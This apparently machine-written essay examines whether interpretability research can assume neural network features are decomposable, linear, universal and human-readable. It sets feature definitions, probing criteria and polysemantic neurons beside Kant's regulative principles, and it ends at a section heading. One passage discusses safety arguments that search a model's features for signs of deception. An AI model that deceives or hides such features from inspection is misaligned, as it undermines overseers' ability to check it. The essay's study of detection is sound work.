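# Can interpretability research assume that neural network features are ordered and human-readable?

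## What a feature is and what the assumption of readable features claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the parts and computations inside the network that produce it. The field exists because nobody writes a network's rules by hand. Engineers choose a layout and training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until the outputs are good. Nothing in this process explains what the finished numbers do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a strange situation for a science that researchers can inspect and change every number in a network exactly and still not understand the whole.

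Most explanations in interpretability research describe a network in terms of its features. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network detects, such as a curve in a photograph or a friendly tone in a review. These explanations usually assume that the features form an order that humans can understand. This readability assumption combines five claims. Evidence against one does not necessarily refute the others, so whether researchers can rely on the assumption depends on which claim they need.

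### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the previous layer supplies 1 and 2, and a neuron has weights 2 and 1 and the constant −1, its output is 2×1 + 1×2 − 1 = 3. This output is the neuron's activation for that input.

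If a photograph produces the activations 3, 1 and 2 in a layer with three neurons, they form the vector (3, 1, 2), a point in a three-dimensional activation space. The arithmetic is the same in large networks, which have layers with thousands of dimensions.

A direction is a fixed vector in this space. To find how far the activations extend along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), multiply entry by entry and add: 0.6×3 + 0×1 + 0.8×2 = 3.4. A second photograph with activations (3, 1, 0) gives 1.8 along the same direction. The first neuron's activation is 3 in both cases, so that neuron alone does not separate the two photographs, while the direction does. (A single neuron is a direction too. The first one is (1, 0, 0).)

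Directions matter because neurons in the next layer compute this kind of sum. A neuron there with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 gets 3.4 before adding its constant and applying its ReLU. A network can therefore store something in a combination of neurons, and later layers can read it as easily as they could from one neuron.

### Three definitions of a feature

The term "feature" has no agreed formal definition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists finding one among the field's open problems. Informally, researchers use the word in at least three ways.

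Some researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a human can name. Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe this human-centred definition in their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, but decline to adopt it. The definition makes every feature readable by definition, so no experiment could find an unreadable one. Suppose a tenth of a network's behaviour depends on properties that people can name, and the rest depends on patterns that nobody can describe. All of the network's features would still be readable, because those patterns would not count as features.

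*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by researchers then at OpenAI about the image classifier InceptionV1, gives another definition, which identifies features with directions in activation space. Its glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a rule that assigns one number to each input, and says that in neural networks features are directions. A separate entry defines a "meaningful feature" as one that genuinely responds to a property someone can put into words. Because the two entries are separate, the claim that features are meaningful could be false. One problem with defining features as directions is that even the three-neuron layer above has infinitely many directions, and the network may make no particular use of most of them. Another is that the definition assumes that whatever the network represents lies along a straight line, which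 is one of the things researchers would like to find out.

The third definition treats a feature as a variable the network computes with, whether or not anyone can name it. For example, a program that checks whether the brackets in a formula match has to count the open brackets, and this count is a variable in the computation however the machine stores it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define features along these lines. They expect that the variables generally won't be neurons, and they make no commitment about how a network stores them. They compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. Bereska and Gavves also want a definition that does not depend on human concepts, and add that a feature must not break down into simpler independent factors. They leave human concepts out partly because changes to an image too small for people to notice can make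 a network misclassify it. Some researchers take this as a sign that networks rely on patterns with no human counterpart.

So whether features are readable is an open question under the other two definitions, but not under the human-centred one. All three definitions are also affected by an ambiguity that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and the external one its content. Which contents a network represents and which vehicles carry them are separate questions. The safest usage follows the third definition and identifies a feature by its content, as a property of the input that a network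 represents and uses, with or without a human name. Under this usage, the idea that directions are the vehicles is one hypothesis.

### How to tell whether a network represents a property

Without a test for "represents and uses", the definition is empty. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: the activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. One of her examples is whether BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, represents grammatical number. Given "The man with the children [blank] at us", BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave".

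The information criterion comes first because it is the easiest to check. Researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts the property, here singular or plural. Harding measures information as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

the uncertainty about the property Z before one looks at the activations h, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below the remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe puts a floor under the information. If half the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

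To test whether BERT uses the information, researchers have to alter its activations so that probes for grammatical number become less certain, ideally falling to even odds, and then check how the output changes. If BERT had been using the information, its preference for "waves" should weaken or vanish. As a control, Harding adds that probes for every other property should give nearly the same predictions as before. Otherwise, the alteration might also have damaged BERT's record of which words depend on which, and that damage could disrupt the choice of verb even if BERT never used number.

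The misrepresentation criterion reverses the intervention. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject, but the probes read "plural" from the activations and BERT picks "wave". Researchers then shift the activations until the probes read "singular", keeping the rest fixed. If the output improves, the activations had misrepresented the number. Activations that carry no information about number don't misrepresent it, because there is nothing to correct. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition and a closely related use condition, but argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and can be dropped as a criterion.

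The use criterion matters most for the readability assumption, because activations can easily contain information that the model doesn't use. The sentence about the man also contains a plural noun, "children", and a probe may well read its number from the activations, even though that number doesn't affect which verb is correct. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) classes the number of such a noun as a nuisance property, in contrast to the causal property that governs the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives further reasons for caution about probes. A probe for parts of speech may really be detecting how common a word is, and even when it detects the right property, later layers may never use it.

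Interventions can also be inconclusive. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text. Probes found spatial information in both. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction had the expected effect. In BAGEL's pathway for understanding inputs, intervening along one direction or a larger set of directions had no effect specific to spatial information. The paper interprets this to mean that the information is present but entangled with the model's general capacity. In Harding's terms, the control condition failed, so the experiment cannot show whether BAGEL uses the information as such.

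Harding's method has two limits. Her test for use depends on which probes are plausible stand-ins for the way the rest of the network reads its own activations, and she leaves that choice open. Her criteria don't require that a human be able to name the property, but training a probe requires examples that someone has already labelled, so the tests can confirm that a network represents a property only if someone has already thought of it.

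### Five claims in one assumption

With features defined this way, the readability assumption comes apart into the following claims:

- Decomposition: a network's activity breaks down into many separate features, few of them active at once.
- Uniqueness: one breakdown into features is the correct one.
- Linearity: the network represents each feature as a single direction.
- Universality: different networks trained on similar data learn the same features.
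- Intelligibility: humans can understand the features that matter for the network's behaviour.

Intelligibility and decomposition tend to occur together in practice, but a network can have the first without the second. For example, a network that outputs the average brightness of a photograph is easy to understand, but it can't be decomposed into rarely active parts because every pixel contributes every time.

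In a network that sorts photographs of animals, one researcher might identify a single dog feature and another a separate feature for each breed. Both descriptions divide the network's activity into parts that are mostly inactive, so decomposition holds, but it is not unique unless something favours one description over the other. Researchers face a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which extract candidate features automatically. Williams and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders produce coarser or finer lists of features depending on the experimenters' choices, and that there is no principled basis for preferring one list.

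Linearity can also fail by itself. A network might store the time of day as a position on a circle, so that 23:00 lies next to midnight. This would be a separate feature with an ordinary name, but a circle takes two dimensions, so no single direction could hold it. Readability can fail while linearity and universality hold. Two image networks might both rely on the same faint statistical pattern in the pixels, each storing it along one direction, even though no human can see the pattern or understand a description of it.

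Uniqueness makes no sense without decomposition, and universality becomes ambiguous if uniqueness fails. When each network has several equally good lists of features, whether two networks share their features may depend on which lists one compares.

### Where researchers make these claims

Olah and colleagues stated most of the assumption in March 2020, as three "speculative claims". The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Together, these claims cover the parts of the assumption that concern decomposition, linearity, intelligibility and universality.

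The evidence for these claims was uneven. The strongest evidence concerned a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each to a different orientation. The essay gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For example, computer-generated curves activate them as expected, the later neurons that draw on them detect circles and spirals, and the team could imitate the detector by setting weights by hand. The evidence for universality, which the essay calls anecdotal, is only that detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture turned up in several image networks. The essay also reports an early example of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated properties, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

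Olah and colleagues made their claims cautiously, comparing them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which lasted and one of which was badly wrong. They meant their own claims both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on useful ways to study them. Advice can be good even when the matching statement is unproven, so it matters which sense a researcher has in mind.

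Six years later the claims look less like proposals and more like furniture. Simon and colleagues, who want a mathematical theory of how networks learn, set out what they take interpretability researchers to be assuming. Many researchers, on their account, proceed as if activations encode the variables of a computation, layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that humans can understand at some level. They also name four "core and often implicit" assumptions:

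- linear representability, meaning that features correspond to meaningful directions;
- locality, meaning that features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network;
- sparsity, meaning that each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs;
- compositionality, meaning that complex computations arise from simpler modules.

Linear representability is the linearity claim, and the other three assumptions describe different parts of decomposition. Simon and colleagues treat universality as a finding with growing evidence rather than as one of the assumptions, and they warn that how similar two networks look depends on the measure of similarity. They would like a theory of learning to establish when the four core assumptions hold and when they fail, which suggests that nobody has established this yet.

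Neither list includes uniqueness. Williams and colleagues find it in how researchers talk, for example when Bereska and Gavves write of "the true, disentangled features" or when others speak of carving networks at their joints. It may therefore be the least examined of the five.

### What a safety argument inherits

Much of the interest in reading features comes from AI safety. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because researchers searched its features for signs of deception and found none. This argument assumes decomposition, because the search must have covered everything relevant. If the researchers could have drawn up a different and equally good list of features, the result must be the same on that list. The argument also assumes linearity if they looked for a single direction, and at least some universality if they used a detector developed on another model.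 Most importantly, the researchers must have been able to recognise a deception feature if they came across one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a general version of this last assumption, intelligibility, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer no argument that it is true, and say that without it mechanistic interpretability may not be an effective route to safety.

Showing that a network contains a particular feature requires much weaker assumptions than showing that it contains nothing harmful, because the second claim also depends on features nobody has found. If researchers identify a direction that tracks deception, and changing the activations along it changes the deceptive behaviour and little else, their result holds even if the rest of the network is disordered.

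## Kant on assuming order in nature as a rule of inquiry

Olah and colleagues presented their claims about neural networks as both fact and advice on method. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) found a similar ambiguity in the natural science of his day. Scientists look for a few simple laws and kinds behind the variety of things, and they keep looking when they fail. Either they claim to know that nature is simple, or they only follow a rule for investigating it. Kant addressed this problem in 1781 and gave a different answer in 1790.

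### What the general laws of nature leave open

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant defends a few very general laws, such as the law that every change has a cause. He thinks we know these laws a priori, meaning without relying on particular observations, because nothing that broke them could be an object of experience for us. The laws are certain, but they are too general for us to work out from them what makes iron rust, or whether rusting has anything in common with burning.

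Kant argues in *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that things of different kinds can act as causes in endlessly many ways, each with its own law, and that we can discover these particular laws only through observation. Suppose every substance responded to heat by a different law. Every change would still have a cause, but a chemist who had studied a thousand substances would not know how the next one responds to heat. McLaughlin (2014) similarly argues in *Transcendental Presuppositions and Ideas of Reason* that even a completely chaotic world could be spatial and causally determined, but we would learn little about it.

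In the first version of the book's introduction, which he later replaced, Kant grants that the general laws already make nature a kind of system. He adds that this doesn't mean humans can grasp nature as a system in its particular laws. He asks what entitles people to investigate nature as though they could.

### Constitutive and regulative principles

Kant first treats the problem in an appendix to the Transcendental Dialectic, a part of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. In the Dialectic, Kant attacks traditional metaphysics, which claimed knowledge of the soul, the world as a whole and God. He argues that human reason always seeks a complete explanation, and that philosophers mistook the idea of completeness for objects they had discovered. In the appendix, he asks what use such ideas have.

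Kant's answer relies on a distinction between two mental abilities. We use the understanding to bring what we perceive under concepts and rules, and reason to arrange those concepts and rules into a whole. Reason in this sense never deals with objects directly, so an idea of reason can't add to our knowledge of what objects there are.

A constitutive principle determines what objects of experience are like, such as the principle that whatever we perceive in space has some definite size. A regulative principle directs inquiry towards a goal without implying that the object meets it. "Look for a common cause behind similar effects" is regulative. Two similar effects with unrelated causes would not refute it, because it does not imply that a common cause exists. Kant holds that ideas of reason have only a regulative use, and that metaphysicians went wrong by using them constitutively.

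Kant illustrates this with an imaginary point, a *focus imaginarius*, where all lines of inquiry would converge. The point lies outside any possible experience, but our various laws look as if they came from a single source there, much as objects in a mirror appear to stand behind the glass. We need that illusion to see what is behind us. Similarly, inquirers who aim at the imaginary point connect their laws with one another and extend them to new cases, and they are mistaken only if they believe they have located the source.

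Kant also has a more concrete example. Nobody finds pure earth, water or air, but the chemists of his time needed these concepts to work out what each ingredient contributed to a reaction. McLaughlin compares this to Galileo's experiments on falling bodies. A roughly round bronze ball in a parchment-lined chute never accelerates quite uniformly, but the experimenter treats it as a point sliding down a frictionless plane, and better experiments come closer to that ideal. Uniform acceleration is a standard for the research, and the experimenter need not claim that any real ball meets it.

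The complete system of nature is an ideal of this kind. Kant connects it with how people test hypotheses. When a general rule is only a conjecture, inquirers take cases they are sure of and check whether those cases follow from the rule. If they all do, inquirers extend the rule to cases they haven't examined. This never proves the rule, since nobody can go through all its consequences. Kant says the unity of nature is likewise "projected", a problem to work on rather than something already given.

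### Homogeneity, specification and continuity

Kant describes the search for a system through three principles. One is the principle of homogeneity, by which inquirers look for the common genus behind different kinds. His main example is the human mind. Sensation, imagination, memory, wit, pleasure and desire look at first like separate powers. Inquirers compare them, asking for instance whether memory might be imagination combined with consciousness, and try to trace them to fewer powers, ideally one.

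His other example comes from chemistry. Chemists had reduced all salts to two kinds, acids and alkalis, and were trying to show that even these were forms of one material. They had also brought the earths, the materials of stones and metals, down to three kinds and then to two. They were still not content, and suspected a single kind behind the two, perhaps even a common principle for earths and salts. (Later chemists found that the earths are compounds of oxygen with various different elements, so there was no single earth to find.)

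The principle of specification is the opposing rule that inquirers should look for further kinds under every kind and suspect differences even where the senses show none. Kant thinks chemists could discover different kinds of absorbent earth (chalk and muriatic earth) only because they were already looking for such differences. There is no lowest kind, because every concept covers what several things have in common and omits some of what distinguishes them, which always leaves room for a narrower concept.

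Inquirers who follow the principle of continuity look for gradual transitions between neighbouring kinds. Astronomers first took the planets' orbits to be circles. When they noticed deviations, they tried the ellipse, a closely related curve. No one had observed comets returning, so astronomers supposed that they followed a parabola, which looks like part of a very long ellipse. Seeing these curves as one family led them to a single cause for all the motions, gravitation. Kant notes that astronomers even imagined comets travelling on hyperbolic paths from sun to sun, which he thought experience could never confirm.

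Kant argues that the principle of continuity can't be literally true of nature, because actual species are separate and a continuous series would put an infinity of intermediate species between any two. The principle gives inquirers only a direction in which to search for intermediates, without specifying how far to go.

Homogeneity and specification would contradict each other as descriptions, because nature can't both consist of a few basic kinds and have no basic kinds. They are compatible as rules of inquiry, because the same person can look for similarities one day and differences the next. Kant uses this distinction to explain why scientists quarrel. Some are almost hostile to variety, while others divide nature so finely that they leave almost no hope of finding general principles. In his day, people argued over whether families and nations have inherited characters or differ only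 through outside conditions. He says neither side had any insight into the matter and each mistook its preference for knowledge. That was fair in 1781, but biologists can now investigate heredity by experiment, so a dispute that starts as a clash of preferences can later become a factual question.

### A nature that nobody could classify

In the Appendix, Kant describes a world where things differ so much in their content that the sharpest human understanding, comparing one with another, could not detect the slightest similarity. He thinks such a world is quite conceivable. In it, the rule to look for a common genus would have no application, and we would have no concept of a genus or any other general concept. Since the understanding works only with general concepts, we would have no understanding either. Kant concludes that anyone who applies the rule to nature presupposes some homogeneity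 in it, though nobody can determine in advance how much.

This case is so extreme that a person in such a world could not even think "another one of those". In the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant describes a milder case, in which things are alike in obeying the same general laws, but their particular laws vary so much that we could not sort them into genera and species. In a footnote to the discarded introduction, he wonders whether Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who classified plants, animals and minerals, could have hoped to design a system if he had had to worry that a stone he called granite might differ inwardly from every other stone that looked the same. Linnaeus could still have used the word "granite" for things of a certain appearance, but he could not have inferred anything else about them from the name.

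The extreme case rules out all thinking, while the milder one rules out most of science. Even if we must assume that we are not in the extreme case, it does not automatically follow that we must assume we are not in the milder one.

### Seeking unity and presupposing it

The Appendix gives two accounts of what inquirers assume, and they seem incompatible. Kant first says that we have to look for a single fundamental power of the mind, but that we "do not assert that such a power must necessarily be met with". He calls this a logical principle, a rule for arranging our knowledge. But he soon adds that we presuppose such unity before we try to find it, and still presuppose it after every attempt has failed. We have "no option save to presuppose the systematic unity of nature as objectively valid". He calls this a transcendental principle, meaning one that concerns the conditions under which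 we can know objects at all.

Kant makes the stronger claim because the rule seems unjustified without it. He argues that if nature's powers could just as well have nothing in common, we would have no right to treat their variety as a disguised unity, and our goal might be quite inconsistent with nature. Yet near the end of the same discussion, he says that the principles are better called maxims, since they rest on what we want from knowledge and not on any insight into the object. He adds that they have "objective but indeterminate validity", and that nobody can give a transcendental deduction of them. "Deduction" here is a legal term for the defence of a claim, in this case the claim to use a principle a priori. McLaughlin counts five such deductions that Kant considers, promises or delivers for regulative principles across the two books, which suggests that Kant was never quite comfortable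 with the result.

Hamid, in *Reason in Kant's Theory of Cognition*, reports that Norman Kemp Smith, who translated the *Critique of Pure Reason* into English, dismissed this part of the Appendix as extremely self-contradictory. The most common response is to keep Kant's weaker statements and treat the principles only as rules of method that are useful to assume in scientific research. Rachel Zuckert, for example, calls the idea of a unified nature an "optimistic placeholder." Her reading fits Kant's attack on metaphysics because it makes no claim about nature beyond experience. But Hamid objects that it cannot account for the passages where Kant insists on something stronger, and that it separates scientific thinking too sharply from ordinary thinking.

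Other readers try to explain the stronger statements. Michelle Grier thinks that the presupposition is an illusion, but an unavoidable and useful one. On her reading, we have to look for the complete set of conditions behind whatever we know, and we can't help assuming that this set already exists. She thinks this illusion is enough to keep science going. McLaughlin replies that the illusion belongs to a different part of the book, and that inquirers can try to unify their concepts without assuming that anything is already complete. Sasha Mudd compares the principles to moral commands, which bind us whatever we want. Hamid answers that moral commands, for Kant, apply unconditionally, whereas principles for gaining knowledge depend on the objects we actually encounter.

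Hamid himself holds that the principles are both regulative and transcendental. On his interpretation, having a concept means knowing which inferences it permits. Someone who judges "this is gold" may infer "this is a metal" and "this dissolves in aqua regia", a mixture of acids. These inferences are valid only if everything that is gold also falls under the wider concepts. Without some such order among our concepts, calling a thing gold would tell us nothing more about it. People therefore rely on the principles whenever they use an empirical concept, not only when they do science.

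One difficulty for this view is that many readers take "transcendental" to imply "constitutive". Hamid points out that Kant's own causal principle is a counterexample. It supplies a rule for seeking the cause of a given event, not the cause itself, and Kant calls it regulative in that respect, although he counts it among the conditions of experience. That seems enough to show that a principle can be both transcendental and regulative. It is less clear that Hamid's argument supports everything Kant wants. "Gold" needs connections to "metal" and to other concepts, but those connections could exist without a single highest genus or a smooth transition between every pair of neighbouring kinds.

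McLaughlin comes closest to making the two accounts consistent. On his reading, the principles are norms, and it makes sense to follow them only if one takes nature to be at least roughly classifiable. Trying to sort things one believes to be unsortable would be irrational. The presupposition may still be false, in which case the inquiry will fail, but he writes that rationality is at stake, not truth. Seeking unity is therefore a rule for inquirers, and they presuppose unity when they follow it. This reading removes most of the conflict, though it requires taking "objectively valid" in a rather weak sense. McLaughlin adds that we sometimes succeed in unifying our experience, so the presupposition can't be entirely wrong. This argument relies on results, so it supports only as much order as people have found.

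### Judging nature as if it were arranged for us

In the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant moves the assumption of order from reason to a third ability, judgement, which he defines as the ability to think of a particular as falling under something general. In determining judgement, we already have the general concept or law and apply it, as when a doctor who knows the signs of measles recognises a case. In reflecting judgement, we have only the particular and must look for a general concept that covers it, as when a doctor compares an unfamiliar illness with others to try to find what they share.

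Reflecting judgement needs a principle to guide its comparisons, or they would be haphazard. The general laws of nature can't provide one, because they don't determine which particular kinds of things exist. Kant argues that experience can't provide it either, because we need the principle to build up a connected body of experience. Logic can't provide it because a logician can teach us to form a concept by picking out what several things have in common, but not whether nature contains things with enough in common.

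Kant calls his principle the purposiveness of nature. In his terms, a concept is a thing's purpose when the thing exists because of that concept, as a chair exists because of a carpenter's plan. A thing is purposive if it has the kind of form that comes from such a concept. The principle is that we should view nature's particular laws as if an understanding other than ours had given them so that we could form a system of experience. Kant adds that we need not assume such an understanding exists. The comparison only describes the kind of order to look for, one that suits minds that have to classify things and explain one law by another.

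Kant finds the principle at work in old sayings, such as that nature takes the shortest way or makes no leaps. He takes these as rules for how we ought to judge, which no psychological study of how people actually judge could establish. The principle is a law we prescribe to ourselves in reflecting judgement, which Kant calls heautonomy, whereas we prescribe the law of causality to nature as an object of experience. A part of nature that proved impossible to classify would therefore not violate the principle.

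Kant thinks our feelings show that we regard the fit between nature and our abilities as luck. We feel noticeable pleasure, sometimes admiration, when we discover that two very different laws fall under one principle, but none when we find that a change has a cause, since every change must have one. He even says we would be content to be told that deeper research must end in a variety of laws no human understanding could unify, although we would prefer to hear the opposite. This is hard to reconcile with the demand in the Appendix to presuppose unity as objectively valid.

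Kant also limits what we may infer from the principle. Earths, stones and minerals are mere aggregates with no organised form of their own, yet we can classify them. So the fact that things fit into a system of kinds is no evidence that any one of them is itself structured as a system.

Teufel (2025), in *Kant and Teleology*, says that Kant retreated to a smaller claim between the *Critique of Pure Reason* and his 1790 book. In the first book, on his account, Kant wanted to support the maxim that nature makes no leaps with an objective principle that nature is continuous throughout. This would have meant that science could in principle explain every part of nature, but Kant had no way to justify it. In 1790 he defended only an assumption of minimal continuity, which we make in judging. Inquirers may still adopt complete continuity as a working maxim, but nature may contain things that we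 can't fit into our scientific explanations, even in principle. Teufel thinks Kant counts beauty and living organisms among them.

Teufel usefully separates the condition that we assume order, which is up to us, from the condition that the world fit that assumption, which is not. Other parts of his interpretation are more contentious. He denies that the principle fundamentally presents nature as serving our needs, because he takes Kant's technical notion of purposiveness to concern only whether a concept helped to cause a thing. He also holds that the understanding does the everyday work of forming and refining empirical concepts, and that reflecting judgement operates at a more basic level. Kant gives this some support when he calls finding general rules a task of the understanding, but the example of Linnaeus and his granite concerns this kind of everyday classification and fits the usual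 interpretation better.

### The argument step by step

Kant never lists his premises, but the two books together suggest the following argument:

1. The general laws of nature leave open whether its particular laws and kinds form a system that we can grasp.
2. We can form empirical concepts and discover particular laws only if we treat nature as having similarities and connections that we can find.
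3. Neither the general laws nor observation can justify treating nature in this way.
4. We cannot give up the search for empirical concepts and laws.
5. If we cannot give up a search, and the search makes sense only on a certain assumption, we may conduct it on that assumption.
6. So we may judge nature as if it were arranged for our powers of cognition.

The first premise looks secure, because in the world where every substance has its own law of heating, each change still has a cause but the chemist can't generalise. This example also counts against the one dissenter Hamid mentions, Béatrice Longuenesse, who thinks that earlier parts of the *Critique of Pure Reason* already establish the order Kant wants.

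The second premise is more plausible the less order it requires. The thought experiment in the Appendix shows that people need some similarity among things to have concepts at all, but not that they need a complete system. In a world where metals fall into tidy families but every disease follows its own course, people could have a science of metals, and they could have the concept of a fever without ever having a science of fevers. So the premise is convincing if it requires only a modest, possibly patchy order, and much less convincing if it requires the single hierarchy that the three principles describe.

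On the third premise, the general laws don't help, for the reason given in the first. Anyone who infers from past success in classifying things that the rest of nature can be classified already assumes that the rest resembles what they have observed. Kant is right that inquiry could not start from such evidence, but once it is under way, inquirers can learn how much order a particular field has. He grants that the success of our guesses about unity is strong evidence that they were well grounded. By the same reasoning, repeated failure should be evidence against them. His remark that people go on presupposing unity after all attempts have failed may accurately describe how they think, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

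The fourth premise holds for inquiry as a whole, because even someone who concludes that nature is chaotic needs concepts to say so. But it doesn't hold for any particular search. For example, psychologists could stop looking for one power behind memory and desire and still keep their other concepts. The argument therefore supports a right to look for order in nature generally, but not a duty to persist with a given project.

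### Whether needing order is a reason to assume it

The most common objection to Kant's argument is to its fifth premise. Paul Guyer, as Hamid reports, argues that people can rationally look for laws as long as they have no reason to believe that nature is chaotic, so they don't need a principle that it is orderly. He argues that such a principle turns our need for a system into "a self-serving delusion", which is not a rational basis for action.

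Guyer is right about any version of the argument that ends with a claim about nature, because needing nature to be ordered does not make it so. Kant comes close to this mistake in the Appendix when he argues that the rule to seek unity would be unjustified unless nature were unified. Hamid concedes that Kant's case would be weak if it rested only on the coherence of inquiry, so Hamid relies on the conditions for having concepts. Those conditions only partly answer the objection. They show that if we have empirical concepts that support inferences, there is some order for them to capture, but they don't guarantee that future discoveries will fit the concepts we have or that a wider system exists.

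The 1790 version is easier to defend because its conclusion is about how to proceed. Rescuers looking for a missing walker in a valley search as if she were alive and within reach, since a search on any other basis would not help her. They may privately put her chances at one in ten, and they are not deluded as long as they don't tell her family that she is safe. Assuming something to guide a search is different from believing it, and the fifth premise requires only the assumption.

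On this reading, Kant and Guyer both allow people to investigate without knowing whether they will succeed, but they disagree about whether inquirers need more than the absence of evidence for chaos. McLaughlin's interpretation gives a reason to think that inquirers do need more. A chemist who assumes that lime and alumina are related knows to compare them next, whereas merely having no evidence against a common kind of earth gives a chemist no particular reason to do so.

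The rescuers weigh the burden of the search against the chance of success, and at some point they call it off. Kant's account has no such rule for stopping. He says that we should regard order as grounded in nature while leaving undetermined "where and how far". Without some limit, supporters of a failing project can use a regulative principle to protect it indefinitely, by describing every failure as unity that they haven't found yet. The principle of specification offers some protection, since it requires inquirers to look for differences as seriously as for similarities. In the case of the earths, chemists made progress by accepting more kinds than they had hoped for.

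Even when the search for order is worth continuing, assuming order is not evidence that it exists. Someone who hopes that all earths are one kind can use that hope to choose which substances to compare and which differences to question, but not as a reason to believe that lime and alumina are the same. Nor can they treat a classification as confirmed because it is tidy.

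## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Many neurons in neural networks respond to several unrelated things. In the image classifier ResNet50, one neuron responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars. Another responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground, and a third to hedge mazes and toy terriers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites these cases from work by Dreyer and colleagues as typical. The simplest order would be one feature per neuron. Bereska and Gavves point out that a complete explanation of such a network would need only a description of each neuron and its connections.

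### What makes a neuron polysemantic

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input, unlike a neuron with one broad meaning. An InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog heads facing left or right has one broad meaning, "dog head", even though earlier neurons detect the two orientations separately. InceptionV1 also has a polysemantic neuron that responds to cats and to the fronts of cars. When Olah and colleagues generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, the images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than a subtle property that cats and cars share.

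The definition relies on a human judgement about what is unrelated. A neuron that seems to mix lipstick with boars might detect one property that nobody has named. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a language model neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may only be responding to a word they share, such as "bank" for a river and for money. The judgement is safest with artificial data. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses input features that are independent random variables, so a neuron that combines two of them is certainly polysemantic.

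Polysemanticity also differs from a distributed code, in which several neurons share one feature. Two neurons that both respond only to curves form a distributed code, but neither is polysemantic. Still, polysemanticity and distributed codes often occur together. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

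Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, always produces some polysemantic neurons. Each feature has to change the activation of at least one neuron, and there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents only two features, "cat" along (0.8, 0.6) and "car" along (−0.6, 0.8). The layer has as many dimensions as features, so there is no superposition. A photograph with a cat and a car gives the activations (0.2, 1.4), whose projection is 0.8×0.2 + 0.6×1.4 = 1 on the cat direction and −0.6×0.2 + 0.8×1.4 = 1 on the car direction. Both neurons respond to both cats and cars, but later layers can still read each feature perfectly because the two directions are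 perpendicular.

That example requires a layer without a ReLU, because a ReLU would turn the −0.6 from a photograph with only a car into zero. Functions such as ReLU that act on each neuron separately make a network's features somewhat more likely to line up with its neurons, and researchers then call the neurons a privileged basis. Bereska and Gavves note that a network may still spread its features over combinations of neurons.

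### Early doubts about reading neurons

In 2013, researchers commonly interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tried this on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). One neuron's top images shared a round stroke at the upper left, and another's shared a straight diagonal stroke. They then picked random directions in activation space and collected the images whose activations extended furthest along each. These images were about as easy to interpret as the neurons' top images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

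This result might occur because random directions really carry meanings, or because people can find a theme in almost any set of top images. If the second explanation is right, the experiment discredits the method and shows little about neurons.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found strong evidence that the method is at fault. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia reported events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one collection would have been confident in a clear interpretation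 of neuron 221.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set was a top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random draws. So the top sentences usually had something in common, but no more often for neurons than for random directions. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

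### How the strongest examples mislead

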